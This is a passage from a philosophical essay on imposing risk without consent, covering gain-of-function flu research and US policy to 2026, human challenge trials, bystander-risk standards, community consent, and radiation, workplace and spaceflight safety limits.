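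Supporters promised two practical benefits, better vaccines and earlier warning of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani report that vaccine developers responded that many vaccines, if not all, were developed without detailed knowledge of how a virus spreads. They also point out that the next pandemic strain may differ considerably from the few that researchers make. As for warning, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu between 2008 and 2013, almost all of them H5N1, but most of the genetic sequences in one major public database were over eight months old by the time they appeared. Even a clear warning may change little. Most of China's live bird markets stayed open although another bird flu, H7N9, had already infected people and spread through the air between ferrets.

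One of their arguments is that a strain that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people, so the results may not tell us much about human pandemics. Michael Imperiale and Casadevall reply that the risk to people would then be doubtful too. The reply is partly right, but the benefits depend more than the harm does on whether results in ferrets apply to people. The finding would save lives only if it applied to people, matched a strain that later emerged in nature, and reached officials and manufacturers who acted on it in time. The virus could kill people if it were contagious in humans and escaped.

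Casadevall and colleagues add that knowledge has benefits nobody can predict. That is plausible for science as a whole, but it is a weak reason to impose this risk, because safer research also has unpredictable benefits.

The people who benefit may also not be those at greatest risk. The bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, says that the benefits will go disproportionately to richer people and countries, where health care is better. A poor country with few hospital beds would suffer more from an escaped virus and might be the last to receive any vaccine the research produced. Even if the total benefit exceeded the total risk, its people could reasonably say they had borne the risk for other people's benefit.

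### Natural pandemics

No one consents to a natural pandemic either. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), one biosecurity expert argues that the research policymakers worry about is far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab".

The comparison with natural influenza is a weak argument. People do not accept natural influenza in any sense that could commit them to accepting more of it, and the laboratory risk adds to the natural one. The objection is much stronger if the research would make natural pandemics less deadly, because stopping it would then also leave people to die without their consent.

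Selgelid gives a hypothetical example in which this happens. Without the research, there is a 10 per cent chance of a natural H5N1 pandemic that kills 100 million people, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. With the research, the chance of a natural pandemic is the same, but there is an even chance that new control measures reduce its toll to 40 million. There is also a 1.1 per cent chance that an accident or an attack starts a pandemic, in the worst case with a strain that kills 2.5 billion. His figures for doing the research come to this:

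| Source of expected deaths | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 10,000,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Accident or attack | 0 | 2,660,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,660,000 |

On balance, the research saves an expected 340,000 lives, because it prevents 3 million expected deaths from a natural virus and causes 2.66 million from a laboratory one. Many of those killed by the laboratory virus would not have died from the natural one. McCarthy required the good to outweigh the burden sufficiently, and this margin is thin. If the chance of useful control measures against a natural pandemic were 40 per cent instead of 50, and the laboratory figures stayed the same, the research would cause more deaths than it prevented.

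Imposing a risk also differs from failing to reduce one. Researchers and their funders expose people to a laboratory virus, but they do not expose people to a natural one, although its victims may have had a claim to more help. People disagree about how much this difference matters, and few would think it outweighs any number of deaths. If an experiment were very likely to prevent a pandemic and very unlikely to start one, the missing consent would be a poor reason to forbid it. The ferret experiments did not meet that standard on the available evidence, because nobody could show that they were likely to prevent a pandemic.

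### Ways of deciding without everyone's consent

Selgelid uses the same example to compare decision rules. Someone who minimises expected deaths would do the research. The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would forbid it, because 2.5 billion deaths are worse than 100 million. But maximin takes no account of how unlikely the worst outcome is, so it could rule out research that was nearly certain to save millions.

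A strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, is even less helpful. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued, inaction may also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids both doing the research and stopping it. He prefers to apply precaution only to catastrophes that are likely enough to matter, but people would still have to agree on how likely that is.

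None of these methods gives any weight to consent. They would recommend the same choice if all the potential victims had volunteered.

In his theory of risk, Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving may meet this standard, since most people benefit from living in a world with cars. Selgelid doubts that science as a whole does, because people benefit from it so unequally. He suggests a more flexible version, in which imposing a risk becomes more acceptable the more equitable the system is. This would permit more research, but it would also let researchers expose some people who gained little if enough others gained a lot.

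He also compares imposing risk with quarantine, which restricts people's liberty, without their consent, to protect public health. Ethicists usually accept quarantine only if there is evidence that it works, no milder measure would do, and the people confined receive compensation and can appeal. These conditions are hard to apply to a virus laboratory. A person in quarantine knows who has confined her and can ask a court to release her, but most people whom a laboratory puts at risk will never hear of it.

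Selgelid's framework has eight considerations, including the importance of the research, the balance of benefits and risks, fairness, democratic decision-making and acceptance abroad. Each is a matter of degree, and a study that does badly on one may make up for it on another, so benefits can at least partly compensate for a lack of public agreement. But Selgelid thinks that people reasonably disagree about how much risk a given benefit is worth, and that in a democracy the public's view should count. The microbiologist David Relman made a similar point more bluntly, calling it unethical to endanger so many people and then consult only scientists.

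This disagreement shows why benefit cannot fully replace consent. A patient who agrees to an operation decides for herself how much danger the likely benefit is worth. But when researchers justify an experiment by its benefit, someone else has made that decision for everyone, possibly someone whose career depends on the work.

### United States policy since 2014

In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The government planned to study the risks and benefits during the pause, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of such proposals. A broader policy in 2024 covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". Experts at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health wrote that the existing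 restrictions were insufficient and that the new policy would set concrete rules for such work.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules to replace the 2024 policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other scientists thought its wording was so vague that it might stop useful, low-risk work.

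The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work on a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

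Research that might fall under the ban goes to a single independent review body, which examines a full assessment of risks and benefits. According to a footnote, reviewers must weigh a study's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm it might do, so benefit can still count in favour of a dangerous project. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review. Guidance for research institutions is due in mid-November 2026.

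Scientists disagree about how much the policy will stop. Lipsitch told *Science* that it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad definitions could shut down work needed against future outbreaks (ASM 2026). The ban applies only to federal money, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded research would take new legislation. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight.

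None of these rules requires the consent of the people exposed. Under the 2026 policy, an institution proposing potentially dangerous work must have a review panel of at least five scientific experts. The government encourages the institution to add members of the local community but does not require it. The national body will publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the public has no vote on them. People abroad have even less influence, although an escaped virus could reach them within days.

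NIH is also rewriting its general biosafety rules. It held six regional listening sessions before drafting them, and NIH (2026) has invited comments on the draft until 19 October. Anyone who thinks the risks are too high can say so, but NIH can adopt the rules anyway.

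## Volunteers deliberately infected in medical trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, usually to test a vaccine or to learn how a disease develops, and watch them closely while the infection runs its course. The people in most danger have all signed up, whereas the influenza experiments endangered people who had not.

Most challenge trials have fewer than 100 participants. A field trial of a vaccine needs thousands, because researchers have to wait and see how many vaccinated people catch the disease in daily life. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) puts the number of challenge volunteers since the Second World War at more than 40,000. Jamrozik and Selgelid found no reported deaths in recent trials and very few lasting injuries, though one researcher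 told them of an unpublished case of apparent arthritis after a gut infection. The 2026 article *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* cites a review of 276 trials in which fewer than 0.2 per cent of volunteers had a serious adverse event, and none died or suffered permanent damage. The trials can still be very unpleasant, and some North American volunteers in cholera studies passed more than 13 litres of diarrhoea.

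Consent is probably stronger here than anywhere else in this subject. Researchers tell the volunteer which microbe they will give her, when, and what it is likely to do, and she can refuse. She also agrees to the infection itself, whereas the passenger in *Morris v Murray* agreed only to a risk.

A volunteer's consent has some weaknesses. The first people to receive a new strain face dangers that nobody can describe to them in advance, and payment may attract people who need the money. But if this consent is too weak to support the argument from participants' consent, hardly any consent will be strong enough. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the argument's second premise, that the participants' consent settles the matter for everyone.

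Good consent normally includes the right to leave a study at any time, but this right can make other people less safe. A volunteer who leaves on the third day of an infection may take the virus home with her. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) lists the right to withdraw among the topics that bear on third-party risk, along with coordination with local public health agencies. Researchers can let a volunteer stop the blood tests and the experimental treatment, but whether they can let her leave the building depends on the danger to others.

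### Zika in 2017 and COVID-19 in 2021

Most adults who catch Zika have a mild illness or no symptoms, but the virus can severely damage a fetus. People catch it from mosquitoes and through sex. In 2016 American researchers proposed infecting healthy volunteers with Zika, and government funders asked an independent ethics panel for advice.

According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the panel concluded in its February 2017 report that a Zika challenge trial could be justifiable in principle, with adequate protection for volunteers and bystanders, but not at that time. The panel thought the known risks to volunteers looked comparable to those of early drug trials in healthy people, according to the trade-press summary *NIH ethics panel vetoes Zika human infection trials*. It worried particularly about fetuses and other people in the community, who generally could not know about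 the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. Scientists did not fully understand how Zika spread or how long an infected person could pass it on.

The panel also doubted the trial's value, because other researchers were already planning field trials of Zika vaccines and it was unclear that a challenge trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk. In an IRB Advisor interview, *Researcher: Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed*, Anna Durbin, one of the Zika investigators, gave a reason to think field trials might be a poor substitute. By the time a vaccine was ready for a large field trial, she said, there might be too little Zika around to test it, and nobody could easily predict where the virus would appear.

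Researchers eventually ran a Zika challenge trial. In Works in Progress' *Life in the time of Zika* (2024), a volunteer describes answering an advertisement for healthy men aged 18 to 40 and letting researchers infect him to test a vaccine. Recruiting men rules out harm to a volunteer's own pregnancy, but a man can still infect a partner.

In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith argued in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* for infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines. Lipsitch had opposed the ferret experiments, but the two positions are reasonably consistent, since the volunteers would consent and the trial would use a virus that was already spreading. They proposed recruiting people from age groups at low risk of severe disease, monitoring them frequently and giving them excellent care. They also favoured people who were especially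 likely to catch the virus anyway, so that taking part might only bring forward an infection they would have had later.

A British team began infecting volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19 in March 2021. Lee and Eyal (2021), in *Do controlled human infection studies put bystanders at higher risk*, describe the study as a search for a suitable dose, a step towards a challenge trial of vaccines. The team put a small amount of virus into the noses of 36 people aged 18 to 29. None had been vaccinated, and screening found no sign that any had already had COVID-19. Each volunteer then stayed in a single room at a London hospital for at least two weeks. Two turned out to have developed antibodies before the dose. Of the other 34, 18 became infected, and 16 of those had mild to moderate symptoms. Nobody had a serious adverse event. On average, the team could recover live virus from an infected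 volunteer's nose until about ten days after the dose.

For people outside the hospital, the most important figure is how long a volunteer stays infectious, because quarantine protects them only if researchers know when to end it. By 2021 doctors had a fairly good idea of how long a young adult with COVID-19 stays infectious, and they could test for the virus before sending anyone home. The Zika panel had no such assurance in 2017, so it could not tell whether two weeks in a hospital room would be enough or far too short.

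Background risk also differed. COVID-19 was already common in Britain, so one more case would have added very little to the epidemic, while most Americans would never otherwise have been exposed to Zika. A person could therefore accept both decisions without thinking that a COVID-19 volunteer's consent did more to justify the risk to her neighbours than a Zika volunteer's would have.

Lee and Eyal ask whether challenge trials are any worse for bystanders than field trials. A COVID-19 challenge trial typically infects a few dozen people inside an isolated facility. A field trial involves thousands of people who live at home, and some of them will catch the disease in the ordinary way and pass it on. People tend to assume that challenge trials are worse for bystanders because the researchers cause the infections, but a field trial also causes some infections if vaccinated participants feel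 protected and take fewer precautions. It would be odd to demand near-perfect safety for bystanders in challenge trials without considering them at all in field trials.

### Two fixed limits on bystander risk

The Zika panel used what philosophers call the Near Zero Standard. Under this standard, researchers may expose bystanders to a risk without their consent only if they can bring that risk close to zero. Margaret Battin and colleagues proposed a second standard, the Ordinary Life Standard. It requires researchers to get bystanders' consent for any risk greater than those the bystanders run in daily life.

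Neither limit depends on what the trial might achieve. Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, objects to such fixed thresholds. She argues that a trial may impose more risk on bystanders the more good it can be expected to do, and that exposing someone to a significant risk for the sake of others, even a risk of serious harm, does not always require that person's consent.

An invented trial shows how far apart these views are. Suppose that a virus kills 1 in 100 of the people it infects. Researchers plan to send volunteers home after a week, when a few may still be infectious, because they can't find volunteers willing to stay longer. They estimate that 200 relatives and neighbours will each have an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the virus, and so an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths among them is

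200 × 1/100,000 = 0.002

The virus is common in one town, where each resident already has a 1 in 100 chance of catching it in a year, and absent from another. The trial might have a 1 in 10 chance of speeding up a vaccine enough to save 500 lives, an expected gain of 50 lives, or it might only repeat a result that other researchers have confirmed several times.

| Trial | Near Zero Standard | Ordinary Life Standard | Limit that rises with benefit |
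|---|---|---|---|
| Promising vaccine, virus common | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Promising vaccine, virus absent | Forbidden | Forbidden without consent | Probably allowed |
| Repeated result, virus common | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The bottom row is the most awkward case for the Ordinary Life Standard, which would allow researchers to endanger 200 people for no benefit because those people are already in danger. This reasoning closely resembles the argument from comparison. Residents of the first town simply live there, and they haven't accepted a 1 in 100 chance of infection in any sense that would permit someone to add to it. A research organisation could also meet the standard by moving its trials to wherever people are sickest.

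There is still a case for running trials where the disease is endemic, because people there need the vaccine most and a volunteer who breaks quarantine adds less to the risk they already face. Jamrozik and Selgelid treat it as unresolved whether researchers may impose more risk on third parties in these places.

The Near Zero Standard gives the wrong answer in the top row, at least if nobody can make the trial safer, because avoiding 0.002 expected deaths does not justify giving up fifty expected lives. Someone might reply that an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying is already near zero. The standard sets no number, so two committees could disagree about the same trial. Its advantage is that researchers cannot get around it by claiming large benefits. A limit that rises with benefit depends on estimates of that benefit, and the dispute over the ferret experiments showed how widely such estimates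 can differ. Frowe's view seems the better account of what makes a risk to bystanders acceptable, but a committee that distrusts its own estimates could reasonably use a stricter rule.

### The gap in American research rules

American rules require researchers to minimise the risks to participants, justify those risks by the expected benefits, choose participants fairly, explain the study to them, obtain their consent and let them leave. An independent board reviews the plan. When participants cannot consent, as with children, most guidelines and regulations also allow research that offers them no benefit only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher.

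According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026), current American rules set no specific limit on the risk that a study may impose on people who are not in it, and do not require their consent. For example, the rules limit the risk to a child who takes part in a study, but set no specific limit on the risk to her if her brother takes part instead and brings the same infection home.

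Resnik (2008), in *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, already noted that the federal rules mentioned only risks to research subjects. Some writers therefore questioned whether researchers and review boards should address risks to anyone else. Others replied that researchers have a general duty not to cause harm, so boards should deal with risks to third parties that they can identify and prevent. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, Seema Shah, who led the Zika panel, says that only "scattered protections" exist for some kinds of bystander. She and other members of the panel proposed a new review mechanism in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), so that someone would consider these risks in advance. Three years later, the federal office that oversees research protections was still holding a workshop on whether researchers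 have a responsibility to third parties and, if so, what kind (OHRP, 2021).

The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch thinks this difference in treatment is hard to defend. According to Steel, she argues that participants and bystanders seem to be moral equals, so it is unclear why one group should get so much more protection. She suggests comparing bystanders with participants who have not consented either. If both face similar research risks, they may be entitled to the same protection, which could mean limiting bystander risks to the "minimal" level that the rules use for non-consenting participants. But people also impose risks on one another outside research, and American tort law requires only that those risks be reasonable. Fernandez Lynch tentatively prefers the "reasonable" limit, since a risk might not need a stricter limit just because a researcher creates it.

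Frowe and Alec Walen both think there is a moral difference between the groups. In *Using, Risking, and Consent*, Walen (2020) points out that a trial uses its subjects as a means. Researchers must expose the volunteers to the microbe for a challenge trial to succeed. They do not need a volunteer's flatmate to catch it, and the trial would go better if he stayed well, so any harm to him is a side-effect. Many moral philosophers think that harming someone as a means is much harder to justify than harming her as a side-effect. On this view, using a person in a risky experiment normally requires her consent, while endangering a bystander does not always require it.

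This distinction explains well why researchers must ask the volunteer, but it does much less to justify leaving her flatmate out of the rules. Harm can be large even when it is a side-effect, and he may be less likely than she is to get prompt treatment. The distinction also does not always favour the researcher. If a team sent infected volunteers home to measure how often the people they lived with fell ill, it would be using those people too, and on Walen's and Frowe's reasoning it should normally need their consent.

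In many trials, researchers could also easily telephone the people a volunteer lives with, even though they could not ask a whole city. McCarthy's exception for cases where asking is unduly onerous would therefore not apply to the household. If someone there is pregnant and the trial involves Zika, the researchers can find the volunteer somewhere else to stay or enrol a different volunteer.

### Whether a community can consent

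Researchers often consult the communities where they work, through advisory boards and public meetings. Some writers hope this could supply the consent bystanders have not given individually. Steel, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, argues that in most cases it cannot.

He first considers using such consultation to get each affected person's consent. Nearly every trial imposes something on outsiders, even if it is only heavier traffic and fewer parking spaces around the clinic. Participants can refuse small burdens, so if bystanders had the same rights, one neighbour could block the trial or withdraw his consent halfway through. This is a version of the paralysis problem, and Steel adds a case that makes it worse. A man who drives out slightly raises a pedestrian's chance of being killed. If he stays in his flat, he slightly raises the chance that the floor will collapse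 on the woman below. If the pedestrian and the woman can both veto these risks and do, he can do nothing permissible, so a general right to refuse risk would be inconsistent as well as inconvenient.

It is more plausible that a community should decide such things together. A town can set speed limits, for example, even though individual pedestrians have no veto over each car. Steel accepts this but argues that a democratic community has usually given its permission already, through its government's laws and regulations, so researchers who obey them need no second permission from a public meeting. Consultation can still improve a study or make the existing permission more democratic, and a government may choose to require it. In the United States, researchers who study emergency treatments without individual consent must consult the community first, but they do not have to do what it wants.

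Steel's distinction affects whether researchers may trade community involvement off against the value of a study. They could never do so if community consent worked like a patient's, but if consultation only adds value, they may do less of it when it would slow down useful research. Steel thinks empowerment and respect justify at most small losses to health.

Steel allows for exceptions, since some governments plainly cannot speak for a group they persecute. He compares such a community to an unconscious patient with no relatives at hand. Doctors sometimes wait for the patient to wake up and decide, and sometimes treat her at once because delay is dangerous and the treatment is uncontroversial. He thinks researchers could likewise test reflective roof coatings that keep houses cooler without first devising a way for the community to authorise the study, since almost nobody wants to suffer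 from the heat. But if a study touches on deeply held values and researchers cannot tell what a fair democratic process would decide, that counts strongly against going ahead.

Letting the affected group decide, whatever the government says, requires knowing who is in the group, which can be hard to settle. Steel's example is a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections among gay men. The trial could affect many gay men who were not in it, by changing infection rates or resistance to antibiotics. But sexual networks overlap, so the results also mattered to everyone else in France who was sexually active, and the affected group has no obvious boundary.

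The main difficulty for Steel is the gap in the rules that he describes. If a legislature has considered how much risk a trial may impose on outsiders and set a limit, a researcher who keeps to it can fairly claim the community's permission. When the rules set no specific limit, obeying them is much weaker evidence that the community has agreed to the risk. Steel could answer that governments leave many risks to general law, and that the public can demand new rules if it dislikes the result. That answer works better for parking, where people can see the cars, than for infection. It also fails for people in other countries, who could catch an escaped infection but never voted for the government that allowed the trial.

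### Limits on what participants can accept

A volunteer may be unable to consent to some risks even when they endanger only her. Most regulations set no maximum risk for consenting adults, but review committees still reject some studies as too dangerous. A common explanation is that a death would damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, find this unsatisfactory because it implies that a very dangerous study might be acceptable if researchers did it in private or while a war distracted the public.

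Another approach compares the risks of research with other risks that people take to benefit others, such as fighting fires or giving a kidney to a stranger. Resnik derived a "1 percent standard" for study participants by comparing the risks of medical procedures, occupations and other activities. Segal and Wendler reply that such comparisons make research consistent with the rest of life but don't show why the risks of firefighting are acceptable. This objection is fair even when everyone who bears the risk has volunteered.

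Segal and Wendler imagine a study that enrols ten competent adults, gives each a 50 per cent chance of dying, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the five expected deaths. They still think the study would be wrong, mainly because of what it does to the volunteers.

Segal and Wendler explain this as a limit on consent itself. One theory holds that people have the power to waive their rights because having it is good for them. This power lets a person invite guests into her home without letting everybody in. But an unlimited power would be bad for people, since they make mistakes and would hardly ever benefit from being able to agree to slavery or Russian roulette. Under what they call the Interest Principle, consent cannot make an act permissible if people are better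 off without the power to consent to acts of that kind. In Smith's example of Russian roulette, B was asleep, but on this account A would still wrong him if he were awake and had agreed.

The principle applies to kinds of act, so people can still consent to a particular act that is not good for them. Otherwise it would rule out generosity, including most challenge trials, and make every bad bargain invalid. Segal and Wendler admit that much depends on how one describes the kind. People may well be better off without the power to accept a 50 per cent risk of death "for the benefit of others", but this is less clear when the purpose is to stop a pandemic that is about to kill millions. Segal and Wendler also say that moral theory cannot decide between, for example, a limit of 1 in 8,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, and leave that to the judgement of reasonable people who know the facts.

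Eyal and Steel have argued that no research risk is too high in itself for a consenting adult. A libertarian would add that competent adults should decide what to do with their own bodies. The dispute over whether to limit risk matters to review committees, which must decide whether to turn willing people away. It matters less to the volunteer's flatmate, because even if she could waive all her own rights, she could not waive his.

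## Separate safety limits for workers, space travellers and the public

American research rules set no specific limit on the danger a study may create for people outside it. Radiation rules do limit the public's exposure, to a much lower level than workers'. Regulators in several fields distinguish between people who chose a risk and people who did not. Because their limits are numerical, we can check how much difference they think choice makes, and whether choice explains the figures.

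### Radiation

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries broadly follow, advises limiting workers' radiation doses to an average of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. Its limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose that reflects the harm the radiation can do. According to the Health Physics Society, the ICRP reached the workers' figure by judging a lifetime dose of about one sievert tolerable, which comes to 20 mSv a year over fifty years.

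Converting these doses into risks requires an estimate of how dangerous radiation is. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used the usual one, a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. That is 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, so a year at the limit carries these risks:

worker: 20 × 5/100,000 = 1 in 1,000

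member of the public: 1 × 5/100,000 = 1 in 20,000

These are the chances that the year's exposure will cause a fatal cancer, probably decades later. Few people come near the limits. In 1992 the average worker at a British nuclear installation received about 1 mSv a year. Accumulating 100 mSv over a career raised a worker's chance of dying from cancer from about 25 per cent to 25.5 per cent.

The ratio between the yearly radiation limits for workers and the public varies by country and has changed over time. According to a minister in Hansard (2002), Britain lowered its limit for workers from 50 to 20 mSv and its limit for the public from 5 to 1 mSv in January 2000. This raised the ratio from ten to twenty, and the current British regulations, from 2017, keep the same limits. The United States allows workers 50 mSv and the public 1 mSv, a ratio of fifty. The higher American ratio is not based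 on a belief that American workers consent more fully than British ones.

The limits for particular parts of the body fit even less well with a fixed allowance for consent. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives annual skin limits of 500 mSv for workers and 50 mSv for the public, but the limits for the lens of the eye are 20 mSv for workers and 15 mSv for the public. Although workers' choices had not changed, the ICRP cut their lens limit from 150 mSv to 20 mSv in 2011, after evidence that cataracts could form at lower doses than it had thought. It left the public's lens limit unchanged.

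The ICRP's advice on pregnant workers does fit the idea that consent covers only the person who gives it. Once a worker declares her pregnancy, the ICRP recommends that the fetus receive no more than about 1 mSv during the rest of the pregnancy. Her employer should therefore protect the fetus roughly as well as a member of the public, although she may have agreed to twenty times that dose for herself.

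Radiation rules have required employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the dose limit. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed to keep its existing dose limits but replace ALARA with specific precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC still assumes that every additional dose carries some additional risk, and it found no scientific basis for declaring any dose completely safe.

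The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could raise the doses allowed in some cases, according to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. Dropping ALARA seems harder to defend for the public than for workers. A worker can at least complain about her recorded dose or look for another job, but someone living near a plant depends on its operator to reduce a risk she never agreed to.

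Some experts would also raise the public limit. A 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory recommended increasing it from 1 to 5 mSv and keeping the workers' limit for now, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits*. The report argued that studies have not shown significant health effects from doses below 100 mSv received slowly. If that is right, the current public limit is stricter than necessary. But evidence about how dangerous small doses are does not show that the public has agreed to receive more of them.

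### Tolerable risk in Britain

HSE has also published limits that apply to many kinds of danger. It thinks no large group of workers should face a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for much of their working lives. For members of the public, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year from any one large industrial plant. HSE generally regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as insignificant, and whoever creates a risk between that level and the limit must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The workers' limit matches the risk from 20 mSv of radiation, and the public's is twice the risk from 1 mSv.

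HSE calls a risk near the upper limits "tolerable", meaning that people will live with it for some benefit if they trust someone to control it. It calls a risk acceptable if people are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE says it protects the public more strictly because workers know about the risks they run and "have some choices in the matter", whereas the public cannot choose and includes people who are especially vulnerable.

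HSE based the figure of 1 in 1,000 on dangerous jobs, judging it to be the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, with only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers facing more. It then decided that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, and pointed out that 1 in 10,000 happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It did not explain why it chose a factor of ten. Michael Barnes, a barrister who had conducted a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living nearby, and HSE adopted that as its benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

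HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* acknowledged in 2001 that the limits had little effect in practice. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. Public concern affected decisions more than the limits did. After four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities, although such activities had a low death rate and licensing was normally for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. People expect those in charge of young people to take great care of them, even when the activity is voluntary.

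For land-use planning, HSE's 2001 guidance advised against new housing near a chemical plant if a typical resident would face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000. This limit was ten times stricter than the general limit for the public, even though people moving into the new houses would have chosen to live there, unlike many of those already living beside a plant. HSE explained that refusing permission for a house is cheaper than making an existing plant safer. Convenience to the regulator and the builder can therefore matter more than whether residents have chosen the risk.

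Britain may soon revise how it uses these limits. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), from a government taskforce, argued that ministers rather than individual regulators should define the national standard of tolerable risk. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry interprets the existing framework. The panel was due to report by June 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Letting ministers set the standard would help voters know whom to blame, but people living beside a plant would still have no individual right to refuse the risk.

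### Wages and job choice

The higher limits for workers are easiest to defend if taking a dangerous job amounts to consenting to its dangers. Economists have evidence for this idea, since dangerous jobs often pay more than similar safe ones. Suppose 1,000 workers are each paid an extra £2,000 a year to take an additional 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. Together they receive £2 million for each expected death. If they knew the risk and had other job offers, it seems reasonable to say they accepted the risk for that pay.

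Both conditions often fail. A miner in a town with one employer may take the job because the alternative is to leave his family, and he may accept the first wage he is offered. In *Environmental Justice* (2002), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette criticises the double standard for workers and the public partly on these grounds, arguing that many workers who face the worst risks get little or no extra pay for them. Some workers will also misunderstand the danger, as the cleaners in Birmingham did. And workers accept a job as a whole, including its pay, hours and pension, so it is hard to tell whether they agreed to a particular risk or just needed the job.

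A defender of the double standard can reply that wages are not its only justification. Employers train radiation workers and measure their doses. HSE describes personal dosemeters and records that inspectors and workers can examine, whereas the public's doses from a plant are too small to distinguish from natural radiation. Since 1982, Britain's nuclear employers and trade unions have run a scheme that compensates workers whose cancers may have come from radiation, without making them prove negligence. In a consultation draft of its recommendations, the ICRP applied the 20 mSv level where the people exposed get some benefit and receive information, training, and monitoring or assessment.

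This is a better defence than one based on wages. Training gives a worker some control over the danger, monitoring shows her when to be concerned, and a record of her dose lets her act on that concern. But none of these is consent. The ICRP draft applied the same 20 mSv level to people sheltering or taking iodine tablets after a nuclear accident, who have not chosen to be there. An employer who trained, monitored and compensated people while forcing them to work would still wrong them.

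The protections also show that regulators do not treat consent as sufficient. If a worker's consent fully justified her exposure, the law would not need to limit her dose, only to ensure that she was well informed. Yet the 20 mSv limit applies even to someone who understands the risk and would accept 40 mSv for double pay. One possible explanation, based on Segal and Wendler's account of medical research, is that workers in general may be better off without the power to accept such doses. Another is that a worker willing to accept 40 mSv would put pressure on colleagues who were not. Either way, the comparison with workers gives a plant's neighbours no reason to accept more danger, because they lack the workers' choice, training, monitoring and pay.

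### Rocket passengers and people on the ground

American law on commercial spaceflight relies much more on consent. Since 2004 companies have been able to carry paying passengers, whom the law calls space flight participants, if the passengers agree in writing. Under Part 460 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations, the company must first tell them about the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and state that the flight could kill them. It must also tell them that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. Before they sign, it must give them the safety record of earlier spacecraft, including how many people have flown and how many have died, and let them ask questions.

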